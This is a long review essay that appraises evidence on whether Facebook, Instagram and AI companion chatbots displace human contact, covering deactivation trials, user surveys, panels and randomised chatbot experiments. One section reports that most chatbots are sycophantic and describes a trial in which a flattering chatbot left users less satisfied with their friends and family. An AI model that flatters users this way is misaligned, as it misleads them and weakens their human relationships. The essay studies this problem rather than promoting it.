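They recruited users through Facebook advertisements and asked each one for the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. A computer had already chosen an offer. Anyone whose price was below it would receive the full offer rather than the price they had named, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. For example, someone willing to leave for $60 would get no more by asking for $120, and would miss out on the payment if the offer was $102.

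The researchers then took the people who had said they would leave Facebook for less than $102 and randomly offered some of them $102 and the rest nothing. To enforce the agreement, they kept checking whether participants' profiles were still visible. More than 90% of those paid to leave complied.

People who were paid to deactivate Facebook freed up about an hour a day. They reported spending less time online overall, watching more television alone and socialising more with family and friends. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they still used Facebook less after the payments ended.

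The increase in socialising is the most direct experimental evidence that Facebook displaces contact with other people. Hall and colleagues found no such increase, but they had only 135 participants. The Facebook study had about 1,600, so it could detect a much smaller change. A weakness of the Facebook study is that participants estimated their own time, knowing they had given up Facebook.

### The Facebook and Instagram trials

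*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger pair of trials, conducted with researchers at Meta, which owns both services. The trials recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off the service for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. The others could earn $25 by staying off for only the first of those weeks.

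Meta deactivated the accounts itself, but participants could log back in if they gave up the money. On a typical day in the last five weeks, 15–20% of the long-deactivation groups used the service, compared with about 90% of the control groups. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the effect of the offer by the difference it made to use. On Facebook, the offer reduced the number of days of use by 87% of the control group's average, so

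effect of staying off = effect of the offer / 0.87

0.060 = 0.052 / 0.87

The outcome was an index of how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Giving up Facebook improved it by 0.060 standard deviations, and giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result no longer met the researchers' threshold for significance once they adjusted for the study's many other outcomes. On average, the changes were equivalent to about four in every hundred people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Facebook effect was 22% as large as the average effect of psychological interventions such as mindfulness training, and the Instagram effect was 15% as large.

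About a quarter of participants let the researchers record their use of smartphone apps. The records show where the time went:

| Service given up | Change in use of that service, minutes a day | Change in use of all apps, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −37 | −9 |
| Instagram | −20 | About 0 |

People who left Facebook moved about three quarters of the freed time to other apps, and people who left Instagram moved all of it. These records of app use are the trials' best evidence about displacement, because the surveys dealt mainly with politics and mood. Facebook users gained 9 minutes a day away from their phones. If they had spent all of it seeing people, their contact would have risen by about an hour a week, but it probably rose by less.

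People in the 2018 study reported a larger shift to life offline. Allcott and colleagues point out that those figures were self-reported, but the dates may matter too. The Covid-19 pandemic limited what people could do offline in the autumn of 2020, so someone who gave up Facebook that October had fewer places to go than someone who gave it up in 2018.

Participants could also keep using WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, so the trials removed the feed but left people with much of their means of talking to friends. If browsing displaces contact and messaging complements it, giving up a service's messaging as well as its feed would be worse for people's social lives than these trials suggest.

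Allcott and colleagues then estimated the effects without using the experiment, by comparing heavier with lighter users and by following the same people over time. Both methods gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign, and the direction of the bias was unpredictable. Most research on social media and well-being uses one of these methods, as did Hall's panel study of social contact.

### What withdrawing a service estimates

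The Facebook trial estimates the effect of spending about five more weeks off Facebook on people who would leave for $25 a week, while almost everyone they know stays on it.

Fewer than 1% of the people invited to the trials completed them, mainly because few people click on such invitations. The researchers weighted the results to match Facebook's and Instagram's users on traits such as education and political party, but weighting cannot make up for the absence of people who wanted more money to leave than the trials offered. A grandmother who sees her family's photographs only on Facebook might refuse to leave for less than $200 a week, so the average would not include whatever she would lose by leaving.

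The effect on contact can also differ between one person leaving Facebook and a whole group leaving. Suppose that five friends arrange a weekly quiz night in a Facebook group. If one of them deactivates his account, he hears about the quizzes late and misses two out of four. If all five deactivate, they arrange the quiz by text and nobody misses any. A trial that withdraws Facebook from one person in each circle would find that Facebook increases contact, even though each circle would meet just as often if everyone in it left.

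The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues with American college students, many of whom used platforms they wished did not exist. That makes sense if they would rather stay than leave alone, but would most prefer that everyone left.

When a service reaches communities at different times, researchers can measure its effect on a whole community, as they did with television. Facebook opened to one American college after another in 2004 and 2005, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40% more than the improvement from leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial. The difference could reflect the effect of a whole campus joining, but the students were also younger than most users in the trial, and Facebook did not yet have a news feed.

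Hall and colleagues caution that people who quit social media probably do not return to the activities they gave up for it, much as the South African children who cut back on television did not simply resume their old activities.

### Withdrawal and expectations

People who stop using a service may feel worse for a while because they have broken a habit. One of Hall's participants kept reaching for a phone on the bus and in class, and called the impulse "creepily instinctual". *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) attributes about a third of social media use to addiction. A trial of a few days may therefore measure mostly the discomfort of stopping, and make the service look better for people than it is.

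The 2020 trials largely avoided this problem. Participants lost access to their accounts on 23 September and answered the final survey between 4 and 18 November, so a question about the past four weeks did not cover the first two weeks without the account. For people who answered late, it also covered some days after they got their accounts back.

Expectations can bias the results in the other direction. Participants know that they have given up Facebook, and those who believe it makes people miserable may report feeling better after leaving, or remember more evenings with friends. Allcott and colleagues had the control group leave too, for one week. This should have reduced the difference in expectations, but the six-week group still knew that they had been away for longer, and they stood to earn $125 more.

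Participants' expectations matter less when software measures the outcome than when participants report it themselves. Someone may believe they have put their phone down when the usage logs show that they switched to YouTube.

### Self-reported and logged use

Outside such trials, researchers usually ask people how much they use social media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 106 estimates of how well such answers match automatic records. The average correlation was 0.38, and people's answers were rarely accurate. Questionnaires about "problematic" use, which ask about experiences such as losing control, matched the records even less closely.

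If the errors are random and the records are accurate, they shrink an association in proportion:

correlation using self-reports = correlation using records × 0.38

Suppose the correlation between recorded use and time with friends is −0.10. A survey that relies on self-reported use would find a correlation of about −0.04, and would need roughly seven times as many people to detect the association. Many findings of "no association" could be real associations hidden by poor measurement.

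The errors may not be random, however. A co-author of the review wrote in Flux that people in psychological distress seem to be even worse than others at estimating their use. If their guesses are just more scattered, the association will shrink further. But suppose they tend to guess too high. If a lonely man and a contented man each spend 60 minutes a day on Facebook, but the lonely man reports 100 minutes and the contented man reports 60, the survey will link Facebook use to loneliness although their use is identical. Adding more people who make the same errors will make the false result look more certain.

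## Surveys and panels of AI companion users, 2024 to 2026

Most research on companion AI relies on what users report about themselves. In the simplest surveys, users say whether the chatbot has helped or replaced their relationships with other people.

### Users' own accounts

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. They collected the answers in late 2021, when Replika still relied partly on scripted phrases and was much less capable than today's companions. The survey included an optional question about how Replika had affected the students' relationships with people. Of the 976 students in the main group, 23% reported that it had stimulated those relationships, 8% reported displacement and 69% reported neither. The other 30 had volunteered that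 Replika stopped them from attempting suicide, and they too reported stimulation almost three times as often as displacement.

At face value, these answers favour complementarity. But the survey excluded anyone who had given up Replika within a month, and even long-term users have to guess what their lives would have been like without it. A user can remember ringing her sister because Replika suggested it, but she can't remember a call she would have made out of boredom if she hadn't been talking to Replika. Users may therefore notice complementarity more easily than displacement.

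The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because people who are unsure may answer based on their general opinion of AI. Two Verasight polls from 11 May 2026 suggest that such answers are unstable. *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026) covers 504 US adults, and *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) covers 496.

| Effect of chatbots on | Better | Worse | No change | Never used one |
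|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of social connection | 10% | 16% | 47% | 26% |
| Loneliness | 10% | 5% | 45% | 40% |

Chatbots seem to do more harm than good in the first poll, but the opposite in the second. Both results could be right, since a chatbot can ease loneliness while leaving someone less connected to people. But the share of respondents who had never used a chatbot also differed by 14 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain in samples of this size. The polls may therefore have differed in more than the outcome measured.

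The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked its 1,000 companion users which conversations they preferred. Of these users, 59% preferred talking with friends and family, 11% preferred AI, and 27% valued both about equally. The 11% amount to about 3% of all adult internet users. A preference for people does not rule out displacement, because a chatbot is available late at night and takes less planning than an evening with friends. Only 6% said that their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with other people, but a chatbot can take up time they might have spent with others without discouraging them.

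In the same poll, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. If they would otherwise have told nobody, those conversations did not replace ones with friends. However, one respondent described crying to the AI "instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family", which sounds like displacement. Another had asked it how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson, which could lead to more contact with him.

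Gallup's survey of young people found that those with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. According to Gault, Gallup's researchers cautioned that this did not establish whether AI supplements human relationships or substitutes for them. The survey also gives a reason to doubt people's ratings of what helps with loneliness, because something can feel helpful in the moment without making a person less lonely over time. Six in ten respondents often or always scrolled through online content when lonely, and those who scrolled found it about as helpful as others found time with people in person. Yet young people with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often.

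### Companionship use and well-being

Researchers can compare users with one another instead of asking them for a counterfactual. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared 1,131 American users of Character.AI in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026.

Companionship was hard to identify. Only 11.8% of participants chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship. Among the 237 who donated their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play, so the user may have been writing a romance without wanting one with the chatbot.

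People who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being, but those who mainly wanted companionship had lower well-being than others who used them just as intensively. This gap was 0.48, almost the same as the gap between single people and people in relationships (0.47). The companionship gap was smaller (0.22) when the researchers controlled for the size of people's social networks instead of how intensively they used chatbots.

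The gap was wider among people who used chatbots more intensively or disclosed more to them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy users may get into the habit of turning to chatbots instead of people, but also that people with low well-being may seek more companionship and use chatbots more. Distress may likewise explain the disclosure pattern, since most of the highly disclosing conversations involved emotional distress, and distressed people have more to disclose. Both patterns were significant only when participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, not when the researchers identified it from participants' descriptions.

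The study's result on social networks is open to two opposite interpretations. With intensity and network size measured in standard deviations from the average,

well-being = 0.25 × intensity + 0.51 × network − 0.11 × intensity × network + other terms

The researchers suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having a large social network. For a user of average intensity, each extra standard deviation of network size is associated with 0.51 more well-being. For someone whose use is one standard deviation more intensive, the association is 0.11 smaller, or 0.40.

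The equation also implies that intensive use goes with a larger gain in well-being for people with few friends. The gain is 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36 for someone whose network is one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14 for someone whose network is one standard deviation larger. That would be social compensation, the opposite of the "rich get richer" pattern in the HomeNet research. Both interpretations follow from the same equation, so the data fit them equally well.

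The researchers found no sign that the association between companionship use and well-being depended on network size, and a Bayesian comparison favoured no such dependence by about 6.5 to 1. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) nevertheless suggested that people with small networks may be particularly affected. People with small networks had lower well-being, as did people who sought companionship, but the study did not find that well-being among people in both groups was lower than the two differences added together would predict.

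### Loneliness before and after chatbot use

The HomeNet researchers compared people who had started equally lonely to see whether heavier internet users became lonelier. A panel study of chatbot users can do the same, and can test for reverse causation with a second equation:

later chatbot use = a + b × earlier chatbot use + c × earlier loneliness

A positive c means that lonelier people increased their use more than others who had started with the same use.

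Folk and Dunn suggest in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. But a low score on their broader connection scale predicted chatbot use, whereas chatbot use predicted loneliness only when they measured it with a single question.

Use may have predicted a change on only one of the two measures for several reasons. The broader scale was more stable, so a change over a year may have been too small to detect on it. Chatbots might make people feel emotionally isolated without changing how connected they are in other ways. Or the result on the single question might be partly due to chance, which is more likely when researchers try several analyses. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

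*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports on another panel, a short one with three surveys. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Among students with more support from people in real life, the beneficial association was stronger and the harmful one weaker, which resembles a "rich get richer" pattern. However, the study concerns how supported students felt, and a student who feels supported by a chatbot may simply be someone who feels supported easily.

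A study led by Aalto University analyzed Reddit posts instead of survey answers. According to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an announcement from the Finnish research institute HIIT, the researchers collected posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users, from one year before they first mentioned using an AI companion to one year after. They compared changes in these users' language with changes among similar people. The Replika users wrote increasingly about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups.

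The timing of the first mention weakens the announcement's claim that this is one of the first long-term causal studies of AI companions. The 18 users the team interviewed often said they had turned to an AI companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. If a break-up both led someone to Replika and made their later posts sadder, matching them with people whose earlier posts were similar would not remove the break-up's effect.

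The posts are also an indirect measure of people's lives. A user who writes "I was lonely until I found Replika" might add to the count of lonely language while reporting that the loneliness has ended. Reddit posts also don't record how often users see friends, so they cannot directly confirm the statement by Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, that "over time, people stop reaching out". The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say definitively whether relying on AI for emotional support is beneficial or harmful.

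### Contact measured only at the end

The 12-month Character.AI panel by Zhang and colleagues is the most direct attempt to link companion use, contact with people and well-being. The team surveyed 1,182 users between September 2024 and September 2025, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year after their first survey.

The panel's clearest evidence is about chatbot use itself. People who used Character.AI more intensively at first tended to still do so a year later, and they also came to use it more for companionship and disclose more to it. These patterns remained after adjusting for their initial use of it for companionship. People who start using it for entertainment may therefore come to treat it more like a friend, although those inclined towards such friendships may also have been the most intensive users from the start.

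The evidence on displacement is weaker because the researchers asked about contact with people only in the second survey. The table illustrates the problem with invented numbers for minutes a day spent with other people. The light user represents what would have happened to the heavy user without the extra chatbot use.

| Effect of heavy use | Heavy user, first survey | Heavy user, second survey | Light user, both surveys |
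|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| None | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Complementarity | 30 | 60 | 120 |

In all three cases, the heavy user reports 60 minutes with people in the second survey, and the light user reports 120. The association Zhang and colleagues found between intensive use and less time with people is equally consistent with all three.

The question was also crude. Participants estimated how much time they had spent with people in person on an average day in the past week, choosing from six answers that ranged from less than 10 minutes to more than three hours. Someone who works in an office or lives with a family could go from eight hours of company a day to four without changing their answer. The question excluded phone calls, so it would have missed any extra calls to relatives that an AI companion encouraged.

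The analysis of time with people adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long participants had used Character.AI, but not for their well-being at the first survey. A participant who was already depressed then might both avoid people and talk to chatbots a year later, which would add to the measured link between chatbot use and less time with people. Adjusting for earlier well-being would have reduced this problem without new data.

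The researchers measured chatbot use and later well-being at the same time. To address this limitation, they replaced each person's use at the second survey with simulated values between that person's first and second answers. The association with well-being stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as the simulated values moved towards the first answer. This makes it less likely that the result depends on the exact timing. However, the association would also be expected to weaken if people's mood on the day affected both how they described their chatbot use and how they rated their lives. The researchers could not run this kind of simulation for contact because they had no first answer for it.

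### How much of the association runs through contact

To estimate how much of the link between chatbots and well-being comes from time with people, the researchers used mediation analysis. This multiplies the association between chatbot use and contact by the association between contact and well-being. For intensity of use, in standard deviations,

association through contact = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

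The total association was about −0.08. Contact mediated a little over a quarter of it, leaving a direct association of −0.06.

The researchers' summary nevertheless describes the links as "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction", apparently because the association between chatbot use and well-being was statistically significant before they accounted for in-person interaction but not afterwards. But the association only shrank from −0.08 to −0.06, and, as with some of the HomeNet estimates, a loss of significance does not mean that it disappeared.

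The researchers repeated the calculation for companionship use and self-disclosure. They also repeated it without the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, whose use they had counted as zero. The shares in the table follow from the researchers' coefficients.

| Chatbot use at the second survey | Use and contact | Contact and well-being | Through contact | Not through contact | Share through contact |
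|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | +0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 | About 28% |
| Companionship | −0.14 | +0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 | About 30% |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 | About 31% |
| Intensity, continuing users only | −0.16 | +0.14 | −0.02 | −0.11 | About 17% |

These shares could be too low. A crude measure of contact is usually less strongly related to well-being than contact itself is, so part of what contact explains is counted as unrelated to it. Even so, these results do not show that contact explains most of the association.

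The amounts are small in any case. A fall of 0.02 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the ranking on well-being to about the 49th percentile. The figure for use a year earlier is smaller still, because people one standard deviation higher on intensity at the first survey were only 0.42 higher at the second:

0.42 × −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.01

Multiplying the two associations also gives an effect only if both are causal. Low well-being can lead people to see less of others, and an illness can reduce both well-being and social contact. If either happens, some of the −0.02 would remain even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's social life.

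### Selective drop-out

Nearly all of the participants who dropped out of the panel had left Prolific, the website the researchers used to recruit and pay them. About 59.5% of the original 1,182 were no longer active there. Of the roughly 480 people the team could still contact, 439 answered, or about nine in ten.

That is a good response rate, but the people who left Prolific were not a random selection. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each standard deviation higher in chatbot intensity at the first survey, and 27% lower for each standard deviation higher in well-being.

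Simple comparisons between the surveys are misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among the 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 in the second, but some of that apparent fall occurred because happier people left the panel. To measure the real change, a researcher would have to compare the 439 people's answers in the two surveys.

Adjusting for well-being and chatbot use at the first survey corrects for much of the drop-out that depends on those traits, but not for drop-out that depends on what happened during the year. For example, an unemployed man who uses Character.AI heavily might find a job, make friends at work and no longer have time for paid surveys. The results would then be missing a case of heavy use followed by more contact. Another heavy user might become too depressed to answer, which would bias the results the other way.

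Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout between surveys with a method called the Heckman correction. They used data from the first survey and the number of tasks each person had successfully completed on Prolific to estimate that person's chance of returning. They then added a term based on that chance to their equations for well-being and time with people. In principle, the method can correct for some unmeasured differences between those who return and those who do not.

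To do so reliably, it needs a variable that affects whether people return but is not otherwise related to the outcome. Here that variable is the number of completed tasks, which was the strongest predictor of returning. An increase of one standard deviation doubled the odds. But it is a doubtful choice when the outcome is time spent with people, because someone who completes hundreds of online surveys may see fewer people as a result.

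The results give some reason for this doubt. The correction term's association with time spent with people (+0.18) was about as strong as that of chatbot intensity (−0.17). People who returned despite seeming unlikely to do so reported more contact. Under the method's assumptions, this reflects unmeasured differences between returners and drop-outs. But many of these people had completed few tasks on Prolific, so the same result would appear if people who do fewer online surveys spend more time with others. In that case, the correction could itself distort the estimate for chatbots.

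### The combined evidence

These studies best support the conclusion that people who lack human connection are somewhat more likely to turn to chatbots for it. Folk and Dunn found this pattern over time, the Aalto interviewees described it, and Character.AI users with smaller networks were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for use. The difference on Character.AI was modest. About 12% of users gave that reason on average, and the share was about 3 percentage points higher among users whose networks were one standard deviation smaller.

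The evidence that companionship use makes people lonelier or less happy is weaker. Folk and Dunn's single question, the Reddit posts and the Character.AI panel all suggest that it does, but results for the vocational students were mixed. The two Character.AI studies should not count as independent confirmation, because the same team recruited American users of the same service for both, and many participants may have taken part in both. More intense use was associated with higher well-being in the first study but with slightly lower well-being in the panel, which adjusted for well-being a year earlier.

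Evidence that chatbots reduce contact with other people is weaker still, because it rests mainly on one question that researchers asked the Character.AI panel only once. The 439 people who answered provided a baseline, so a third survey could show whether those who use chatbots more go on to see less of other people. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies include at least three surveys.

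## Experiments with AI chatbots, 2025 and 2026

Researchers have also tested chatbots in randomised trials, which avoid the selection problems of the Character.AI panel. Most so far are adoption experiments, in which researchers ask people to talk with a chatbot for a few minutes a day. In a trial published in November 2026, researchers instead paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using it.

### Relief after a conversation

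*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2023 experiment that randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking with a chatbot, talking with a person, watching YouTube or sitting alone with no device. Before and after, participants answered three questions about how lonely they felt at that moment. The table gives average scores out of 100.

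| Activity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking with a person | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot's effect depends on which row one subtracts:

compared with doing nothing: −6.8 − 4.9 = −11.7

compared with YouTube: −6.8 − (−3.1) = −3.7

compared with a person: −6.8 − (−7.1) = +0.3

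YouTube is a more realistic comparison than sitting in silence without a phone, since few lonely people would otherwise spend the evening that way. The paper concluded that the chatbot reduced loneliness and YouTube did not, because only the chatbot group's change was statistically significant. But the test results imply a margin of error of about 4.7 points on the difference between the two changes, so the chatbot may have been no better than YouTube. Only 54 people talked to the chatbot and 37 watched videos.

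In a second, week-long trial in April 2024, one group talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day, and a control group only answered the loneliness questions. In the chatbot group, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it, but the relief does not seem to have lasted until the next day. Before their conversations, people in the chatbot group were roughly as lonely as the control group, which averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. Loneliness also fell over the week in both groups, perhaps because participants found the daily questions caring.

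### What the chatbot is compared with

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with the kind of contact it might displace. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Both texting groups exchanged eight to ten messages a day, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, but Sam was no more effective at reducing it than the journal. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, says in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that the team had expected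 the chatbot and the student to help about equally.

A student therefore loses nothing, on average, by talking to Sam instead of keeping a journal, but if Sam replaces texting a classmate, both students miss out on feeling less lonely. The loss might be smaller for people who aren't new students, since new students live among hundreds of others who are also looking for friends.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either talk with Replika or play word games alone for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, on an 18-question measure of social health, or on people's relationships. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

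The word games also took as much time each day as Replika did. If ten minutes of either activity crowds out a phone call, both groups lose the call and the comparison shows no difference. Such a trial can detect displacement caused by what a chatbot offers, such as the feeling of having already talked a problem through, but not displacement caused only by the time it takes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika at a follow-up four weeks later.

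Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. But the researchers scored impact by its distance from a neutral answer, so someone who found Replika very harmful got the same score as someone who found it very helpful. The result therefore cannot show whether the relationships improved or worsened. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to see Replika as humanlike. Those who did had started with a stronger desire for company, which might itself explain what they reported.

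*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which every group talked to a chatbot. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults had a conversation of five to ten minutes each weekday with one of five versions of the same model. The researchers made the model's replies more or less relationship-seeking by adjusting the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned both the version and the topic, which was either personal matters or British government policy.

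The warmer versions had no detectable effect on social health, a combined measure of loneliness, contact and support, compared with the colder ones. The estimate was 0.04 standard deviations in their favour, with a margin of error of 0.06, so any difference was probably small. Both kinds could still be harmful if they affected social health to a similar degree.

People became more attached to the warmer versions. They reported more sadness when conversations ended and more intention to seek AI companionship in future, both by 6 points out of 100. They also found the warmer versions more engaging, but this difference shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this pattern could lead to displacement if people keep returning to conversations that do them no good and have less time for healthier activities. That would probably take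 more than ten minutes of use a day, so it might appear only after a trial like this one had ended.

The measured effect of conversation topic also depends on the comparison group. After a month, people who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also had a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. Compared with this group, people who discussed personal matters had no worse emotional health, and people who discussed policy had better emotional health. Personal conversations may therefore have looked harmful only because policy conversations were beneficial. However, people were not randomly assigned to the separate group, so comparisons with it are weaker evidence.

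### Why the amount of use was not randomised

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their condition.

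AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* sums up the trial by reporting that heavy use "doesn't make people feel good", which treats the second result as an effect of use. The researchers randomised the voice and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. The comparison of heavy with light users is therefore as open to selection and reverse causation as a survey would be.

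Imagine that the chatbot affects nobody. In every condition, 20 people out of 100 happen to have a bad month, talk to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day and finish with a loneliness score of 3. The other 80 talk for five minutes and finish with a score of 2. Each condition then has the same average,

(20 × 3 + 80 × 2) / 100 = 2.2

and the researchers correctly find that the condition made no difference. They also find that heavy users are a full point lonelier than light users, in every condition. Cathy Fang put the question to AI Frontiers herself, asking "Is loneliness causing the increase in usage", or the reverse?

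The same article reports that, at low and moderate levels of use, people who used voice were less lonely than people who used text, but that this advantage declined at high levels. The problem is less obvious here because the researchers randomised voice and text. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so the heavy voice users may be different sorts of people from the heavy text users.

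### Seeing people less, or enjoying it less

Most chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested how three weeks of sycophancy affect people's view of their friends and family. They assigned 1,364 US adults to discuss personal problems every other day with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one or one that challenged them, or to use no AI for the study.

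Participants with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral chatbot, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with other people. The flattering chatbot may therefore have reduced the quality of their interactions but not the time spent on them, a form of displacement that a time diary would not record. However, because the comparison is between two chatbots, the same difference would appear if flattery left satisfaction unchanged and three weeks of balanced advice improved it.

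The flattering chatbot most likely caused the difference by setting a higher standard. The neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but in the flattery group the gap was only 0.13 points. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would need more effort to understand them. They were also more likely than the neutral group to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough, which may keep them from calling a friend even when they have time.

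The strongest evidence that starting to use AI reduces human contact comes from France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, split evenly between the groups, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. People in the AI group found the conversations pleasant, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. The researchers had planned to measure both real-life contact and loneliness, according to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026).

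A trial this large can detect effects of about 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically significant loss of contact may be small. Because the trial compares AI conversations with ordinary life, its results also include whatever people lost because the conversations took up time, unlike those of the word-game trial. But it cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of being told to dwell on one's personal life every day. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. Writing about one's troubles in a diary might do the same, and a group assigned to keep a diary would have shown whether it does.

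### Two weeks without ChatGPT

All of these researchers told people to use a chatbot in a particular way, mostly for personal conversations that many would not otherwise have had. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead studied people's existing use. Its authors include Dora Zhao, who had worked on the Character.AI studies, and Robert Kraut, who led the HomeNet research. Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that companionship is a small part of what people do with AI assistants, and that nobody had settled how the more mundane uses affect them.

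Between May and July 2026, the team recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Of these, 84% said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3% of the conversations the researchers collected. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. They included the one-day break to make the study's purpose harder to guess and to keep drop-out similar in the two groups. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

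Each effect below is the difference between the groups in how much they changed from the start of the trial, except in the last row, which compares the groups after adjusting for their starting values.

| Outcome | Effect of the two-week break, standard deviations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
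| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Number of interactions, daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising, daily reports | +0.13 | No (p = 0.077) |
| Time spent working, daily reports | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |

The break had no significant effect on people's emotional state or their overall psychological well-being.

On average over the fortnight, the rise in time spent socialising could have been due to chance. But the gap between the groups widened by 0.024 standard deviations a day, and that trend was highly significant. If it was a straight line, the gap went from roughly

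0.13 − 6.5 × 0.024 ≈ −0.03

on the first day to

0.13 + 6.5 × 0.024 ≈ +0.29

on the fourteenth. That is what one would expect if people needed time to arrange to see each other. Unlike the South African children who cut back on television, these adults seem to have begun seeing more people within days.

### How much weight the result can bear

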